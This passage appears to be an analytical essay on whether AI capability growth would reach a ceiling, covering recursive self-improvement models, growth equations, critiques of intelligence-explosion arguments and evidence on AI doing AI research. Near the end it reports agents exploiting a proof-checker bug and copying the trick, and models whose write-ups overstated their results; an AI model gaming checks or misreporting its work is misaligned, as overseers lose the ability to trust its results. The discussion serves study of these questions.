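Some researchers think current methods will keep improving for a while and then stop, because small steps from today's designs won't lead to the best ones. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes this argument about scientific discovery. He says AI has mastered induction (inferring a rule from many examples) and is quickly getting better at deduction (working out what follows from a rule), but has no mechanism for abduction (proposing a new explanation for something puzzling).

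Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Einstein couldn't have got it by induction, because there were too few observations that Newton's theory failed to explain. He couldn't have deduced its basic principles either, since his deductions started from them. Einstein described a jump from experience to principles. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably have done the mathematics if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks a system would need a realistic internal model of the physical world to come up with those assumptions.

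This explains why the next peak might be far away, but it doesn't show that language models can't reach it. Zahavy calls them structurally incapable of the jump, but a model can propose any hypothesis it can write down. The hard part is choosing a promising one from an enormous number. Reinforcement learning may improve that choice, as it improves the choice of chess moves, and the abstractions Mullainathan saw in the Erdős result suggest that it sometimes does.

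Genewein and colleagues give a more general reason to expect local peaks. Every practical learning method makes assumptions about the world, because it would otherwise have too many possibilities to search. These assumptions speed up learning at first, but they can later prevent the system from finding a solution that doesn't fit them. More computing power won't help in that case, and further progress requires a different method.

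The usual reply is that researchers, unlike a hill-climbing program, can decide to start again with a different method when progress stops, and they have done so before. In the early 2000s neural networks usually gave worse results than other methods, and most AI researchers preferred those, but a few groups kept working on neural networks. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next best entry, and most of the field soon switched. Those few groups did roughly what Wright thought small populations do, working with a worse design for years until they found a way to a better one.

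The reply is weaker if everyone is improving the same kind of design. Chollet complained in 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", drawing money and people away from other ideas. A new method usually starts out worse than one that thousands of engineers have refined, and a company under pressure to release a better model every few months has little reason to invest in it. That pressure should ease if current methods stall, and Genewein and colleagues expect major changes of method mainly in response to such a stall.

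There is little sign so far that small steps have stopped working. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold each year for a decade, mostly through many small changes. But progress can stay steady right up to a limit, so we can't infer from this trend how much improvement is left. Researchers could also run out of ideas for new methods. In that case people would belong to Kelly's second class, able to imagine a greater mind but not to design one, unless they could create the conditions for one to emerge.

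### What would settle it

Repeatedly failing to improve a design doesn't prove that it is the best possible. It may be only a local peak, meaning that it is better than the designs close to it. We can check all eight designs for a system with three on-off switches, but 1,000 switches allow about 10³⁰¹, far too many to check. The best evidence for a general ceiling would be several unrelated methods that all stopped improving at about the same level, even with much more data and computing power. If one method stopped and another went past it, the first had only reached a local peak. This happened in chess when programs using learned networks overtook those using evaluation rules that people had written by hand.

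A larger model trained only on old texts would help test the abstraction barrier. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of such text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If the model rediscovered something important and the researchers could rule out leaks from later texts, it would be hard to defend the claim that the barrier exists. A failure would be informative only if modern models of the same size could make comparable discoveries beyond their own training data.

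A better test would use an invented world whose laws don't resemble ours, so that the model couldn't have learned them from text. The model would have to do experiments there, find the laws and use them to predict what would happen in situations it had never seen. Researchers could give physicists the same world and the same number of experiments. Zahavy's argument implies that the physicists would find the laws from a few puzzling observations, while the model would need a great many examples or would fail, as Mullainathan's model did with the planets.

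## Whether systems that design their successors would reach a ceiling

A process of small improvements gets stuck when no small change helps, but a designer can plan a large change in advance. If people built a machine that was better than they are at designing machines, it could design an even better one, and so on. Good predicted in 1965 that this process would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the broader term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, even if people still do most of the work.

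A chain of machines that each design a better one might never start, because the first machine might not be good enough at design. A nuclear chain reaction keeps going only if each atom that splits causes at least one more to split on average. Similarly, an AI that can tidy up its own code but can't come up with a better design would soon run out of improvements to make. People could keep improving it until it passed the threshold, unless they were also unable to design a greater mind, even if they could imagine one. If the chain did start, it might reach a fixed limit, or the improvements might get smaller with each new machine.

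Shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. Suppose a typical adult and the first AI both score 100 on some scale, and the AI's first successor scores 140.

| Generation | Score if each gain is half the last | Score if the nth gain is 40/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 160 | 160 |
| 3 | 170 | 173.3 |
| 4 | 175 | 183.3 |
| 10 | 179.9 | 217.2 |
| 100 | Just under 180 | 307.5 |

The gains in the middle column are 40, 20, 10, 5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 80. If the best human scored 200, these machines could improve forever without catching up. The gains in the last column also shrink, but their total eventually passes any number, though it takes 12,367 generations to gain 400 points. The two columns are identical for the first two generations.

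The height of the ceiling in the middle column depends on the first gain. A first gain of 60 points instead of 40 would have put the ceiling at 220, above the best human.

### Growth with and without a ceiling

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equations that researchers use for such chains. The most common is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r expresses how much ability helps with further improvement, since doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

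| r | Type of growth | Each later doubling takes | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 1.4 times as long | About 75 years |
| 1 | Exponential | The same time | 10 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long | Just under 2 years |

If r is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite time, which in the last row is the end of the second year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then.

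None of these rows has a ceiling. Even when r is below 0, growth keeps slowing but eventually passes every level. Showing that r is less than 1 is therefore an argument against an explosion, but it doesn't establish an upper limit. The same is true of an argument from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows roughly as T log T over time T, which is barely faster than a straight line but still has no limit.

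To get a ceiling, the equation needs another term:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

The new term removes only 1 per cent of the growth when A is 1 per cent of K and half when A is half of K, and growth stops when A reaches K. The result is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Hyperbolic growth can also level off. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

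### How long each generation takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but building a successor takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. He retells an example from Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after takes six months. Speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

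Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation took at least a month, there could be at most 12 in a year, and each would add a finite amount. Ord proves that such growth requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one.

How quickly each system designs its successor doesn't determine how capable the chain can become. If the first system starts at 100 and later generations add 40, 20, 10 and so on, the ceiling is 180 whether each generation takes a day or ten years. Shorter generations only bring the chain close to that ceiling sooner.

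Ord thinks generation times probably can't get close to zero. A new technology for making chips can take decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but such changes soon run out if the model itself stays the same. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI took over the research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off.

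### Six places to stop

People who discuss intelligence explosions sometimes assume that they would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists five other possibilities.

| Ceiling | What stops the growth |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must do experiments and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead |
| Resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it is slow |
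| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computing power far less well than some other design |
| Training data | The available data lacks much of what some skills require, especially what people can't put into words |
| The starting system | Weaknesses of the first AI stall the climb before it reaches any of the other limits |

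The last ceiling could be only slightly above the human level, or below it. Ord suggests that a system might struggle with its growing size and complexity. For example, if each new version had ten times as much code, later versions might eventually spend all their effort finding mistakes. Two chains that started from different systems could then end at different heights, like the ceilings of 180 and 220.

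A chain of systems that stops improving in one respect may still improve in another. Genewein and colleagues compare better designs to genetic evolution, useful data inherited from earlier systems to human culture, and specialisation to the division of labour. They point out that even with all the right books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. People's abilities have risen enormously through culture and specialisation while their genes have hardly changed.

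### More researchers or better ones

In many recent models, A stands for efficiency, or how much AI labour a company gets from a given amount of computing, rather than intelligence. If an AI that is as good as a human researcher becomes a thousand times cheaper to run, the company can run a thousand of them for the price of one. Ord calls rapid growth of this kind an efficiency explosion. In Bostrom's terms, it produces speed or collective superintelligence, but not necessarily quality superintelligence.

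Ord regards these models as a minimum, since the extra researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that today's designs would succeed at work no program can score, even with unlimited computing.

The choice of measure can also make modest progress look explosive. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 10,000, and finally none. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises to infinity, but the share of tasks done correctly rises only from 99 to 100 per cent. The AI is now perfectly reliable at those tasks, but they may still be easy ones.

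Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that quantity can't always replace quality. He suggests that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while if only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

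For progress to keep accelerating without more computers or staff, the returns to research on both efficiency and capability must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. A return of 1.07 means that doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ about tenfold. His equations model whether progress accelerates, but they include no ceiling, so they cannot show where it would end.

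### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet's first claim was that there is no general intelligence for a machine to increase. He wrote that human intelligence is specialised in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied that generality comes in degrees. A program that always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of landing heads is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, soon does well with any coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, a pattern the rule cannot detect. Each of these predictors is more general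 than the one before, and there is no obvious reason why people should be the last in the series. But the only more general predictor Yudkowsky names is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run.

Chollet also argued that if solving problems depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are too similar to one another to test this. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but that would have been a poor reason to think humans couldn't. This reply seems right, because the range of intelligence within one species tells us little about what is possible outside it.

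The essay's third argument was that only a whole civilisation, not an individual human or AI, can design an intelligence greater than its own. Yudkowsky's counterexample was a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Their numbers did not make up for how badly they combined their thinking. Chollet could answer that Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's games. But an AI could start with humanity's knowledge too, and a million copies of it would be more like a civilisation than an individual.

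Chollet's best argument was that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He made it in a later interview with the AI Podcast, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he also called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". His essay gave the example of science, which has far more people and better tools than it once had, yet advances at a roughly constant rate. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. He broadly agreed that recent science has not sped up, but blamed human bureaucracies, which he thought a single unified AI would not have. He gave no evidence for this explanation.

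Even if Chollet is right about science, steady progress (the first row of the growth table) has no upper limit. He wrote that self-improving systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement", and only sigmoidal improvement, which follows an S-curve, ends at a ceiling.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that we have good reason to expect it to become thousands of times more intelligent soon afterwards. He says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds Chalmers's evidence insufficient. He objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing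 computers.

His next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but by the end of that period each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. According to Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called a similar effect the "complexity brake".

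Genewein and colleagues answer that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that better chips, larger investments and more efficient programs together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost in a little over a year. This argument is convincing for an 18-fold increase in difficulty that took four decades, but less so if difficulty compounds with every generation of AI, as Thorstad expects, because the number of researchers would have to keep multiplying too.

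Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers two likely bottlenecks, the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. It concludes that both would slow progress but have plausible workarounds. Even without workarounds, bottlenecks of this kind limit the speed of improvement but need not stop it.

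He adds that physical limits are already slowing the growth of computing, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But this limit applies to one type of hardware, and physics allows machines far more powerful than brains or today's chips.

His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Ord's paper contains a partial answer. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its rating rises linearly but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. This answer doesn't apply to weather forecasts, where there is no similar reason to prefer the exponential description.

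These objections make a sudden explosion less likely, but they are much weaker reasons to expect a ceiling near the human level. Thorstad himself says that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know.

### How much AI research AI can do

The threshold for starting a chain of systems that design their successors is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI companies now use AI in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but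 failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

The 46 per cent figure measures how often agents finish work that a person has already chosen and defined. It would change if staff gave the same agents harder tasks. Longer tasks also need more supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that they still set the priorities and judged the results.

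*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to designing a successor. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

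Epoch AI's test measures whether a model can have a good new idea and make it work. Its results are compatible with OpenAI's, because a model may complete half of the tasks it is given without being able to come up with those tasks itself. But Epoch AI compared the models with a single successful method out of everything the field had tried, and most human researchers would probably not have found that method either.

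Other evidence suggests that coming up with new ideas is harder for AI than carrying out known ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a similar distinction between shallow and deep improvements. An AI system made one part of AlphaFold's software more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version, and experts said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people cut the training time by 21 per cent with Muon, a new way of adjusting the model's numbers that came from original research.

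Today's systems can speed up parts of the chain, but there is little evidence that they could keep it going without people. They may be close to the threshold or far below it, and the tests that could show which are also the hardest to score.

### Experiments and judges

The bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues list include research getting harder and the time experiments take. Even AI systems that think very fast have to wait while a new model trains. New chips take longer still, because someone has to build and test the machines that make them. These delays slow the development of successors but don't determine how capable they can become.

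Difficulty judging the results could create a ceiling. Improving systems requires telling better ones from worse ones. People can do this while they understand the work, but once a system surpasses its judges, two of its answers may look equally good to them even though one is much better. If the process then rewards whatever impresses the judges, the systems it produces may become more convincing without becoming more intelligent.

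Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it turn a hard problem into a trivial one, and others copied the trick, so the agents' scores no longer measured their mathematical ability. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

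A better checker solves the problem of judging successor systems in mathematics, but nobody has an equally reliable way to score general intelligence. Judging systems by real scientific progress is possible, but slow and noisy. Successive systems could therefore reach different ceilings in different subjects, far above the best humans in mathematics and perhaps not far above their judges in some others.

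### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion unless we already know the form of the equation. The same is true of a ceiling, as the two columns that began with 140 and 160 illustrate. But some observations would make a ceiling much more likely.

It would be most useful to record the size of each generation's gain separately from the time it took. If each generation improves as much as the last but takes twice as long, progress is slowing without approaching a limit. If each generation takes the same time but gains half as much as the last, a ceiling is more likely. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

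Another test is to add whatever seems to be in short supply. If progress recovers when researchers get more computing power, better data or a new type of chip, a bottleneck caused the slowdown. If successive systems still level off when researchers have plenty of everything, the limit is probably in the design, though a very different design might still do better.

Tests can also become too easy to measure further progress. Scores on an exam have to level off near 100 per cent, even if the models taking it are still improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI needs for AI research are getting harder to measure. If nobody can write harder tests fast enough, the lack of suitable tests could be mistaken for a ceiling.

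The evidence is mixed on whether progress is accelerating, but it shows no clear ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, though this may not be true of work that is hard to check. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at records of improvement on seven computing problems, including training a small language model and playing chess. Unlike discoveries in mathematics and computer security, progress on these problems showed no clear acceleration, even though AI had contributed to two of them. That is evidence against an explosion in those areas so far, but progress there has continued at its old rate rather than levelling off.

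Anyone who thinks a ceiling is near could estimate where it is from the gains between successive systems. For example, if scores rose from 100 to 140, 160 and then 170, each gain would be half the previous one. That pattern would suggest that the next gain would be 5 points and that no later system of the same kind would reach 180. A single system of that kind that scored 181 would prove the forecast wrong.
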